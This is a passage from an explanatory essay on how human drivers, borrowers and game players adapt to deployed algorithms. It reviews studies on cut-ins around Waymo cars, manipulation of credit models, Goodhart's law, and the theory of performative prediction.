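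In one of the paper's examples, a leader chooses T or B and a follower chooses L or R. Without a commitment, they play T and L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to B, the follower's best reply is R, and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to B in secret, the follower still plays L, and the leader gets 1 according to the stated payoffs. (The paper's text gives 2, apparently by mistake.) The leader commits to B in both cases, so the difference in payoff depends entirely on whether the follower can see the commitment.

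On the motorway, usually only some drivers will know the car's policy. If a share v of drivers know that the car always gives way, it brakes in 10% + 20% × v of encounters, and exceeds the 15% limit once more than a quarter of drivers know. People can also adapt to a policy that does not exist. Mishra and colleagues include a case in which one agent responds to a reward that the designer has secretly withdrawn. If drivers wrongly believe that the baseline car always gives way, 30% of them cut in and half of those have to pull back. Drivers therefore pull back in 15% of encounters, compared with 5% when they know the baseline car's actual policy.

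Drivers have to learn a car's policy, so its visibility depends on how often they meet such cars and whether they can recognise them. With a few unmarked cars on the road, the post-policy answer should be about right. If unmarked cars make up half the traffic, drivers can learn that cars in general have become more willing to give way, without recognising which ones are unmarked.

People's responses to a policy are harder to classify when nobody notices the policy. Suppose a fleet leaves gaps half a metre longer than human drivers do, and no one notices. People may still cut in more often, because longer gaps are easier to enter. If their willingness to enter a gap of any given length hasn't changed, they are only reacting, and an interactive model that includes gap length will predict the increase. But after a year of easy gaps, they might become more willing to enter a gap of any length,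 without being able to say why. Kenton and colleagues count learning from repeated trials as a way of becoming aware of a change, so on their view these drivers have adapted. This seems right, because the policy has changed the drivers' reaction rule and the verifier's estimate of that rule is now wrong, whether or not anyone can explain why.

### Drift, confounding, attack and Goodhart's law

Behaviour can also depart from an engineer's model for reasons that have little to do with adaptation. Driving habits change with fuel prices, new roads and an ageing population, whatever policy the automated car follows. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls this intrinsic drift, and calls a change caused by the deployed model itself performative drift. Ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish the two. For some or all cases, the paper's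 method replaces the model's predictions with labels assigned by feature range, so that cases in one range receive one label and cases in the next receive the other. After a fixed period it swaps the labels. If cases keep becoming more common wherever a particular label is in use, the predictions are causing the change, because a trend with some other cause would not follow the swaps.

In simulations of 100,000 cases, the method detected more effects when the periods between swaps were longer, and often missed weak ones when they were short. False alarms occurred in up to 20% of runs, although the significance level was 1%. A car company could alternate policies in the same way, but each would have to last long enough for drivers to learn it. The experiment could also miss adaptation altogether if drivers had learned to cut in from meeting a rival's cars and could not tell the two makes apart.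 Alternating one company's policy might then have no visible effect, and the company could mistake adaptation to the industry's policy for drift.

Confounding is an error in the original data. Tolstaya and colleagues trained their model on the paths that cars took, and two cars often slow down together because both drivers have seen the same obstruction. A model fitted to this data may predict that the second car will slow whenever the first does, even when the first has no reason to. This error is part of b(π₀) − b̂ because it exists before anybody adapts, but unlike sampling error, it doesn't shrink as engineers collect more data of the same kind. Braking at random moments would remove it, but engineers wouldn't learn from a few random brakings how drivers behave once they expect a different policy.

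Cars with learner plates blur the boundary between reacting to an action and adapting to a policy. Suppose that learners brake readily and that other drivers, knowing this, cut in on them more. If the data don't record the plates, the plates confound the relation between braking and being cut in on, and an analyst would want to adjust for them. But the plates affect how often drivers cut in only because those drivers have adapted to how learners drive. Comparing cars with and without plates would be one of the few ways to see adaptation in the baseline data, and adjusting for the plates removes that comparison.

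Most drivers who cut in want a place in the lane and would much prefer not to crash, whereas an attacker wants the system to fail. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) makes this distinction for image classifiers. A strategic opponent alters an image to get a result it finds useful, while an adversary gains from any error at all. The adversary is an extreme case of the strategic opponent. A classifier trained to resist adversaries was right on 79.8% of unaltered images, compared with 93.1% for one trained normally. A verifier that treats every driver as an attacker would likewise reject many policies that are safe among ordinary drivers. If it assumes milder motives, its guarantee depends on that assumption being correct.

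Some people both attack a system and adapt to it. A fraudster who brakes sharply so that the car behind will hit him wants the insurance money, but he can get it only if that car fails to avoid him. If he picks automated cars because he has learned how they respond, he is also adapting to them. It is more useful to count him as an attacker, because the average behaviour of drivers would not help predict his, and one such person can cause a crash.

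Goodhart's law is often mentioned together with the Lucas critique. Its popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*). The economist Charles Goodhart's original wording, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is about statistical regularities that collapse when someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, and only the one they call adversarial requires other agents to respond. In the other three, a measure can fail because selecting high scores also selects lucky errors, because extreme scores occur in conditions where the old relation no longer holds, or because acting on the measure disturbs the causes behind it, as when a builder uses wind measurements to site so many windmills that they slow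 the wind.

Engineers who pick the best of a thousand policies by simulated safety score are likely to choose one whose score is inflated by simulator error, even if every other driver follows a fixed program. If true safety and the simulator's error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the chosen policy's true advantage over the average policy is, in expectation, half its advantage in score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that for some reasonable distributions the measure and the goal become uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, among the very top scorers. Any loss from other drivers adapting to the chosen policy would be additional.

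Goodhart's law and adaptation coincide when people manipulate the measure itself. Suppose the car treats a flashing indicator as a sign that a driver is about to move over, and makes room. Once drivers learn this, some will indicate just to open a gap in case they want it, and the indicator will become a worse guide to what drivers intend. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, analyse this kind of case, in which the training data are clean and people later manipulate the inputs at a cost. For certain forms of that cost, they propose judging each candidate set of coefficients by how well it would predict after people had manipulated their inputs in response to it. This means asking the pre-policy question about each candidate before choosing one. The answer depends on the cost of manipulation, which their model treats as known.

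## Measured adaptation to deployed algorithms

So far, most measurements of how much people adapt to deployed systems come from road traffic, but few of these studies separate adaptation from the reactions that an interactive model would already predict. The clearest evidence of adaptation comes from other settings, including an experiment in Kenya that paid people to fool an algorithm.

### Cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars

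The earlier claim that drivers leave smaller gaps ahead of Waymo's cars comes from a May 2026 study by Alhuraish and colleagues. They searched 25,906 recordings, each about nine seconds long, from Waymo's cars on highways and main roads in US cities. They found 706 cases in which a human driver cut in ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 in which one cut in ahead of another human driver nearby. The median gap, from bumper to bumper as the vehicle entered the lane, was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres ahead of human drivers.

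The two groups came from different traffic, with the vehicle cutting in travelling at a median of 51.7 km/h ahead of the Waymo car and 37.7 km/h ahead of human drivers. When the researchers kept only cases where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median distances were 7.51 and 9.25 metres respectively, so speed doesn't explain most of the difference.

A smaller median gap sounds more dangerous, but the rest of the distribution complicates this:

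| Gap at entry | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

68.0% of the gaps ahead of the Waymo car were under 10 metres, compared with 51.8% ahead of human drivers. But the shortest gaps were less common ahead of the Waymo car. Whether it faces more risk than human drivers therefore depends on the hazard function, which gives the probability that a cut-in at each gap ends in a crash.

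Whether the Waymo car has a higher crash risk than the human drivers depends on the hazard function, as two invented examples show. If ten in a million cut-ins under 10 metres end in a crash, and one in a million of the rest, the Waymo car's distribution produces 7.1 crashes per million cut-ins and the human drivers' produces 5.7, so the Waymo car's risk is 26% higher. If only gaps under 5 metres carry the higher risk, the figures are 1.8 and 2.3, and the Waymo car's risk is 21% lower.

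The share of cut-ins under 5 metres was 5.3 percentage points lower for the Waymo car than for human drivers, and the share between 5 and 10 metres was 21.5 points higher. The Waymo car's risk per cut-in is therefore lower only if, relative to gaps over 10 metres, a gap under 5 metres adds more than about four times as much risk as a gap of 5 to 10 metres. The actual risk would also depend on whether the gap was opening or closing, and the paper is inconsistent about this.

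To give a guarantee, the engineers also need to know how often drivers cut in. The study found 4.5 times as many cut-ins ahead of human drivers as ahead of the Waymo car, but this figure isn't adjusted for the number of human-driven vehicles in view, so it cannot show whether people cut in on the Waymo car more often. The study is also far too small to measure rare behaviour. Even if none of the 706 drivers had left too little room, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 235 drivers do, while the invented motorway example depended on a share of one in 100,000.

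Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars allow at least 2 metres of extra distance when vehicles are alongside. This may well be sensible, but the figure is based on how drivers behaved towards cars following the old policy, and they may behave differently towards cars following the new one.

### What a snapshot can't show about learning

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller gaps. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car that they know will not contest the space, or they may unconsciously accept less room because the car brakes so reliably. The second would be a case of risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk when one feels safer. The researchers also acknowledge that Waymo's cars keep longer following distances, which may create the space for these cut-ins. Drivers would then be reacting to larger openings rather than adapting. The longer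 distances might also explain why so few vehicles ended up within 5 metres of the Waymo car.

To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know how drivers changed over time. This study compares two sets of encounters from the same recordings and does not follow any driver from one encounter to the next. It has no measurements from before the cars arrived and no record of how many automated cars each driver had already met. The difference could have appeared in the first week or still have been growing. The study probably understates how far drivers would eventually adapt if most of them had little experience of Waymo's cars, but it may overstate this if they were responding to a novelty.

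The recordings are also older than the paper's date suggests. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) points out that the dataset has contained the same 103,354 clips since 2021, so it mostly reflects driving policies from before then. The researchers filmed robotaxis and the traffic around them from a helicopter in Phoenix in January 2023, and compared the footage with Waymo's data. The behaviour they filmed fell outside the range in the dataset, which underrepresents short headways and abrupt braking, the behaviour that matters most for crashes. They can't say how much of the difference is due to newer software, different roads or the way Waymo smooths its recordings.

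Another analysis of the same dataset is more favourable to human drivers. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, sorted 7,636 lane changes into two clusters, which they call cooperative and defective, using features such as how long the manoeuvre took, how sharply the vehicle crossed the line and how fast it moved sideways. Their counts imply that human drivers were cooperative in 61.4% of lane changes ahead of a Waymo car and 56.9% ahead of another human driver. The two analyses could both be right, since a driver can leave little room and still move over smoothly. But Chung and colleagues present their work as a demonstration of a method, and warn against drawing conclusions about behaviour from it because of the dataset's inaccuracies.

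### Comparing one automated policy with another

A comparison between human-driven and automated cars varies many things at once. Comparing how people treat automated cars with different policies would be more informative, because engineers have to choose between those policies.

*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) compared Waymo's cars with a test fleet run by the ride-hailing company Lyft, using about 2,600 encounters at junctions where every approach has a stop sign. Roof sensors made both kinds of car easy to recognise, though neither company had told drivers what driving policy its cars followed. Lyft's cars were more cautious than Waymo's. When a Lyft car crossed after a human driver, it reached the point where their paths met an average of 7.35 seconds after the other vehicle had left it, compared with 4.68 seconds for human drivers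 in the same data. In Waymo's data, the averages were 5.33 seconds for its cars and 4.08 seconds for human drivers.

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that human drivers took advantage of Lyft's cars more often. Their main evidence is graphs showing which vehicle was on course to arrive first. With Lyft's cars, the human driver more often went first after being on course to arrive second. This is consistent with exploitation, but a car that slows down early loses its lead even if the other driver does nothing unusual.

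Their second piece of evidence is how hard each car would have had to brake for a human driver who went first. When paths crossed, this averaged 0.65 metres per second squared for Lyft's cars and 0.39 for Waymo's. The researchers take this as a sign that human drivers bully Lyft's cars more, but the average for human drivers in Lyft's data was almost the same, at 0.61. A fairer reading may be that people treated Lyft's cars much like any other vehicle, and that Waymo's cars would have had to brake less hard than the human drivers around them. The two companies also collected most of their data in different cities.

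A simulator removes the difference between cities. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, June 2026) analysed how 50 licensed drivers in virtual reality dealt with three automated cars at a four-way junction. One car always yielded, one never did, and one followed a model trained on encounters between human drivers. The simulator matched the automated car's speed to the participant's, so both reached the junction at about the same time. According to the paper's counts, participants went first in 76% of encounters with the car that always yielded, 58% with the car that followed the model and 5% with the car that never yielded.

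The researchers summarised the participants' behaviour with *response maps*, linear formulas that predict how hard a driver accelerates or brakes from both vehicles' positions over three seconds, with a half-second delay for reaction time. They had enough data to fit separate maps for 31 of the 42 combinations of car type, junction layout and crossing order. At a junction where neither vehicle had right of way, the maps showed drivers accelerating early with the yielding car but holding back with the other two. At another junction, drivers braked when the yielding or the responsive car was near, but accelerated behind the car that never yielded, because it was soon out of the way.

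These maps show that a car's policy has a large effect on what people do around it, but they aren't good evidence of adaptation. The three cars moved differently, so the drivers were reacting to different movements. Even a single fixed reaction rule could produce three different maps, because a straight line fitted to one part of a curve differs from a line fitted to another. The paper describes the differences as significant, but it shows them as heat maps without testing them statistically. A clearer test would let each participant learn what one of the cars usually does, then have all three cars approach identically and see whether the participants still behaved differently.

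### Studies that found little or no change

*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to distinguish adaptation from a change in circumstances. Sixty-three drivers each drove a simulated motorway four times, with automated trucks making up 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the traffic in random order. As the share of automated trucks rose from 20% to 80%, the proportion of following time that drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle fell from 28.5% to 18.1%.

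This apparent increase in care among automated trucks came from drivers following trucks more often. They spent 8% of their following time behind a truck at the lowest level and 48% at the highest, and they always kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars. Their gaps behind each type of vehicle did not change. The totals are consistent with drivers following closely about 31% of the time behind a car and 5% of the time behind a truck, whatever the mix of traffic. In the notation used earlier, the reaction rule ρ stayed the same and only the states it applied to changed. A verifier with a model fitted at the 20% level could therefore have predicted behaviour at the 80% level, provided that the model distinguished trucks from cars.

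However, each drive lasted about eight minutes, and the four together spanned about 46 minutes, so adaptation that takes weeks could not have appeared. Chen and colleagues also cite simulator studies that did find a change, including one in which drivers followed more closely after travelling beside automated vehicles with short gaps between them. The participants were mostly students in their twenties. Differences between individuals accounted for 52% to 77% of the variation in the main outcomes, so a few people could have changed a great deal without moving the average.

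Field tests with real automated cars have given mixed results. Chung and colleagues describe a Dutch test in which 18 participants accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways around an automated car, although one comparison of how they followed other cars showed no significant difference. In a test by Xiangmo Zhao and colleagues, drivers treated an automated car differently only if they could recognise it. If the car moved the same way whether or not it was recognisable, this is fairly direct evidence that people respond to their beliefs about a car's policy as well as to its movements. Rahmani and colleagues add that only the drivers in Zhao's test who trusted the technology followed the automated car more closely.

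Larger studies of recorded traffic have mostly found that people follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. A 2024 paper by Yiru Jiao and others, cited by Rahmani and colleagues, questions this finding and suggests that the difference could come from biases in what automated cars record, differences between the drivers, or the distinctive way the cars drive. The direction of the effect is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain, and none of these studies shows how quickly it develops.

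### Paying people to game a model

The strongest evidence of adaptation comes from a field experiment in Kenya, because the researchers controlled both the algorithm and what people knew about it. Some lenders there use a statistical model of borrowers' phone use to decide how much to lend, and borrowers have learned what raises their limit. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitates these services. It recorded how 1,557 people used their phones and paid them based on that data.

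They first measured how hard each habit is to change by offering randomly chosen participants money to alter one, for example by making more calls in a given week or receiving fewer texts. People changed their outgoing messages more easily than their incoming ones, and texts more easily than calls, which cost more. They also changed simple statistics, such as the average length of their calls, more easily than complicated ones, such as how much that length varied.

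The researchers then rewarded people for being classified in a particular way. One message offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. The researchers told some participants more than others about how the model made its guess. On average, this disclosure reduced the predictive performance of ordinary models by 23%, compared with about 8% for models that took into account the measured difficulty of manipulation.

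This is a large effect, and people produced it deliberately in a short time. It depended on what they knew about the rule, which supports the earlier point that adaptation requires a visible policy. The percentages measure a model's accuracy, not how much people changed their habits, and they would probably be different for a real loan, because a borrower has more at stake than a participant in an experiment and has months to learn from other borrowers.

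The method may be more useful to a verifier than the figures. Björkegren and colleagues created new incentives before any lender used the model, which let them measure responses that baseline data could not have contained. They also learned which inputs would stay most reliable. This approach would be much harder to use on a motorway, because researchers cannot pay people to cut in dangerously.

Björkegren and colleagues also describe cases from before the current wave of AI. In one, people under-reported owning flat-screen televisions by 16% in a follow-up survey after a census had asked about them, apparently to seem poorer. They guessed that a rule might exist without being told of one. In another, local officials in Colombia learned the rule that decided who qualified for a social programme, and the manipulation that followed corresponded to 7% of the national health and social security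 budget. Much of this adaptation came from people inside the institutions that applied the rule.

*Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of how language models handle financial documents, reports a 2023 finding by Cao and co-authors that companies changed how they write their official filings once machines commonly read them. The companies could know that software would read their filings without knowing what any particular investor's program did with them. Such a change also affects investors who never altered their software, because a program trained on filings written for people now has to interpret text written partly for machines.

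### When people know they are dealing with an AI

Laboratory games can show how people treat an AI when everything else is the same, but the results are mixed. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computer-controlled players, which concluded that people behave more selfishly towards them and try to exploit them. It also cites an experiment in which people cheated machines more than they cheated other people. Both findings fit the idea that drivers exploit cautious self-driving cars.

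*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports experiments with five games involving trust, cooperation, coordination and fairness. In all five, people made choices that led to lower payoffs when their partner was an AI than when it was human. People may refuse to cooperate with a new system even when cooperating would benefit them, so an engineer cannot assume that they will take whatever it lets them have.

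People may also change their behaviour because an AI is learning from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for a few dollars, according to WashU Arts & Sciences, the researchers' own faculty. Participants who were told that their decisions would teach an AI how to play were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money.

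The participants knew that the AI would learn from them, and they changed their behaviour within a single session, before anyone had deployed the AI they thought they were training. The problem is therefore in the baseline data and, like confounding, it remains when engineers collect more data of the same kind.

Collecting the data without telling people might avoid this, but it would raise obvious objections. Ending the data collection may not be enough. Participants kept insisting on fair splits after Treiman and colleagues told them that their decisions no longer trained the AI.

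## Performative prediction: when a model changes its own data

When people adapt to a deployed model, its owner will usually collect new data and refit it. People then adapt to the new version, so the new data go out of date as well. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first appeared in 2020) sets out a theory of when this cycle settles down and how good the resulting model is. The theory covers any model whose use affects what it predicts. For example, if a bank's model predicts that a borrower will default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

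Economists had already worked on a simpler version of the problem. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself by influencing the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose the forecast and the outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. A graph of the outcome against the forecast then runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal where the two are equal. At that point the forecast comes true, even though publishing it influenced the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues extended this idea to models that make a separate prediction for each person and may never fit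 perfectly.

### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the parameters of the deployed model. (In Lucas's equation, θ described people's behaviour rather than the model they respond to.) The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the data distribution that results from deploying that model. For the automated car, θ would describe the car's policy, and D(θ) would include how often drivers cut in and how much room they leave. D(θ) therefore plays the same role as b(π).

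Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, which is the penalty for the model's error on a data point z. The *performative risk* is then

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the model's predictions and the data on which they are judged. Ordinary machine learning ignores the second effect.

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this model's deployment produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment would produce. Engineers can check stability by refitting the model on data collected after deployment. If they get the same model back, it is stable. To check optimality, they would have to know how people would respond to every other model, including those that nobody has deployed.

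### A coin that follows its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X, equal to 1 or −1, determines which way the coin leans. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, but the true probability is

½ + μX + εθX

Here μ is the coin's natural lean and ε is how strongly the forecast affects it. The loss is the squared error. In this example, μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2.

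Before anyone deploys a model, a coin with X = 1 lands heads 70% of the time, so ordinary learning gives θ = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the true frequency to 74%. Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.24, and deploying and retraining again gives 0.248. Each round replaces θ with μ + εθ, where μ = ε = 0.2, so θ approaches the stable point, μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimum is higher, at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

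| Deployed model | θ | Forecast of heads when X = 1 | Actual frequency | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| First retraining | 0.240 | 74.0% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| Second retraining | 0.248 | 74.8% | 75.0% | 0.1877 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has the lowest risk even though its forecasts are too extreme, because the exaggeration makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, fitting the present data, from *steering*, moving the data to where the loss is lower. On data from before any deployment, the optimal model has a loss of 0.228, compared with 0.210 for the ordinary model. Its influence on the coin then reduces its loss by 0.044, while the ordinary model's influence reduces its loss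 by only 0.016.

Stability is more useful than optimality in a behavioural model, because a verifier needs an accurate description of how people behave under the deployed policy, and an optimal model can be systematically wrong about the behaviour it produces. However, stability does not indicate that the outcome is good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that accurate predictions of this kind are often undesirable.

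### When retraining converges

Whether retraining settles down depends on how strongly people respond. Perdomo and colleagues measure the response with the *Wasserstein distance*, also known as the earth mover's distance. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. If every driver who cuts in leaves 30 centimetres less room, the distribution of gaps moves by 0.3 metres. If one driver in a hundred leaves 5 metres less and the rest do not change, it moves by 0.05 metres. The distribution map is *ε-sensitive* if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

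W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters. In the coin example, moving θ from 0 to 0.2 changes 4% of the outcomes, which is 0.2 × 0.2, so the ε in the coin's formula is also its sensitivity.

Unlike Lucas's argument, this definition limits the size of the adaptation error. If engineers knew ε, they could say that behaviour under a new policy differs from behaviour under the baseline by at most ε times the distance between the policies. The limit grows as the search for a provably safe policy moves away from the baseline.

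The main theorem has three conditions:

- The loss is β-smooth: its slope with respect to θ changes by at most β per unit of change in the data or in θ.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex: as a function of θ it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ everywhere.
- The sensitivity ε is less than γ/β.

Under these conditions there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

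To see why, write G(θ) for the model that retraining produces from the data that θ induces, and take two models a distance d apart. By ε-sensitivity, their data distributions are at most εd apart. Because the loss is smooth, this difference in the data changes its average slope at any given point by at most βεd. And because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, such a change in slope can move its minimum by at most βεd/γ. Therefore

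‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

When εβ/γ is less than 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, so repeated retraining leads them all to the same stable point. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the distance to the stable point shrinks by a factor of five with each retraining, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

Convergence can be slow. With a factor of 0.2, three rounds are enough to reduce the error to a hundredth of its original size, but with a factor of 0.9 it can take 44 rounds, or 44 years if people need a year to adapt to each version. Until then, each version of a car would rely on a guarantee based on how drivers treated the previous version.

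Retraining is harder with finite data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on samples gets within a distance δ of the stable model, but the sample size their result requires grows as (1/εδ)ᵐ, where m is the number of variables in each record. With ten features and one outcome, halving δ multiplies the required sample size by about 2,000.

They also show that retraining can fail if any one condition is missing:

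| Missing condition | Loss and people's response y | What retraining does |
|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | Loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1; y = εθ | Jumps between 1 and −1 for ever, however small ε is |
| Smoothness | A strongly convex loss with a sharp kink; y = εθ | Jumps between 2 and −1/(2ε) |
| ε below γ/β | Loss (y − θ)²; y = 1 + εθ | At ε = 1, adds 1 to θ every round, and no stable model exists; above 1, moves ever further from the stable model |
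| Any finite sensitivity | Loss (y − θ)²; y is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise | Alternates between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists |

In the first case, the loss is a straight line, so a slight change in its slope moves the best model from one end of the range to the other. These are worst cases. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a credit-scoring model that took one small step towards a better fit each round instead of refitting completely. The model converged when ε was small, although none of the values they tried met the conditions of the corresponding theorem.

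Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that common algorithms reach a form of stability under much milder assumptions than earlier work required, if one uses a mixture of the models they produce along the way. The earlier assumptions excluded cases in medicine and education where people act once a prediction crosses a threshold.

A stable model is also close to optimal when people respond weakly and the loss curves sharply around its minimum. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.083.

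The limit L on how fast the loss can change is a problem for safety specifications. A crash either happens or doesn't, so a tiny change in the gap can take the loss from 0 to 1. In the motorway example, if two more drivers in every 100,000 left 5 metres less than before, making their cut-ins dangerous, the share of dangerous cut-ins would triple from one in 100,000 to three. The distribution of gaps would move by only a tenth of a millimetre, so a small ε does not rule out such an increase.

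### People who pay to change their features

The distribution map describes people's response without explaining it. *Strategic classification* is the special case in which the response comes from individuals who pay a cost to change their features. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, describes the usual order of moves. An institution announces a rule, people see the rule and alter their features, and the institution classifies them on the altered features. A person who starts with features x chooses the x′ that maximises

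value of the decision on x′ − cost of changing x into x′

These choices, together with the distribution of people's original features, determine D(θ).

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants in whole points, with equally many applicants at every score, and only those with a true score of at least 60 would repay. A loan is worth 10 to each applicant, and adding a point costs 1 but makes nobody more likely to repay. Applicants add points if they at least break even. When the bank approves everyone at 60 or above, an applicant at 53 pays 7 to reach 60 and comes out 3 ahead. An applicant at 48 would have to pay 12, so does nothing. Everyone from 50 to 59 therefore reports 60 and gets a loan.

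If the bank finds out who would have repaid, it will see that most people reporting 60 would not have, and raise the threshold to 61. Applicants adjust, and the threshold rises a point at a time until it reaches 65. The people reporting 65 now have true scores from 55 to 65, and six of those eleven scores are good enough, so no other threshold fits the data better. Retraining stops there, although the bank is still approving everyone from 55 to 59, whose true scores are too low. The optimal threshold is 70, because only applicants with true scores of 60 or above find it worth reaching. At that threshold the bank makes no mistakes, but creditworthy applicants have to pay for up to ten points they would not otherwise need.

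Podimata points out that people can also change their features by improving. A student who studies harder to pass an entrance test may become a better student, and then the outcome changes along with the feature.

In their credit simulation, Perdomo and colleagues used a smoother version, in which an applicant's utility falls in proportion to the predicted risk and to the square of any change the applicant makes. The applicant's best response is then to move from x to x − εθ. Everyone shifts by the same amount, so these assumptions about individuals imply an ε-sensitive map.

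### A smooth response or individual utilities

A modeller who works with the aggregate response needs to know only ε, not why people respond. But ε has to hold for every pair of models, including untried ones, and the modeller can't determine it from baseline data. A modeller who starts from individual utilities can calculate the response to an untried rule if the assumed values and costs are right.

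Those assumptions are demanding. According to Podimata, most of this literature assumes that people choose the best possible response, and the standard model gives everyone the same utility function and full knowledge of the rule. Podimata considers the last assumption far from the truth. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about D(θ). Under D(θ), people can respond to a model's exact parameters, but most institutions keep their models private. Some researchers therefore let the response depend only on the model's predictions.

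Models built from individual utilities can also predict jumps in behaviour that real populations rarely show. In the bank example, applicants at 50 add ten points while those at 49 add none. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report two further problems that Meena Jagadeesan and others identified: stable models can disappear when some people do not act strategically, and rules that are optimal under the standard assumptions place an especially heavy burden on the people they classify. Jagadeesan and her co-authors propose adding noise to individual responses, which makes the conclusions about stability more robust.

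The motorway example had the same kind of jump, because mild drivers all started to cut in once the car gave way more than two-thirds of the time. No finite ε can describe that. But if the mild drivers' thresholds were spread evenly between 50% and 90%, the share of encounters with a cut-in would rise by half a percentage point for each extra point in the rate of giving way. A population can therefore respond smoothly even if no individual does, though the modeller still has to know how the thresholds are distributed.

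### Does the same model always produce the same data?

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the map D is fixed, so that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. This assumption makes the theory tractable but conflicts with much of what is known about adaptation.

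People take time to respond to a model, but D(θ) describes only their eventual behaviour. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that traffic might settle within hours of a change to a navigation system, while borrowers might take years to learn how a lending model works. To account for this delay, Gavin Brown and co-authors replace D(θ) with a *transition map*, in which the new distribution depends on both the deployed model and the previous distribution. In a simple version, a fixed share of people respond in each period. If a tenth of the drivers who haven't yet adapted do so each month, a one-month trial shows only 10% of the eventual change, and a one-year trial shows 72%.

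Behaviour also drifts for reasons unrelated to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add this drift to the theory. In their version, the distribution at time t is

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

where Pₜ is an outside distribution that the model does not affect and αₜ is its share of the data. Retraining now contracts if ε is less than γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest value of αₜ. This condition is easier to meet, because part of the data no longer responds to the model. But the stable point moves whenever Pₜ does. Suppose that half of all tosses come from an outside coin whose lean alternates between 0.1 and 0.3. The stable value of θ then alternates between about 0.17 and 0.28, and a model refitted every round is always close to the value that was right for the round before.

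Lee and Zrnic still keep D fixed. They mix outside data with people's responses, but this does not change how anyone responds to a given model. Their setup would not cover drivers who gradually get better at exploiting the same car.

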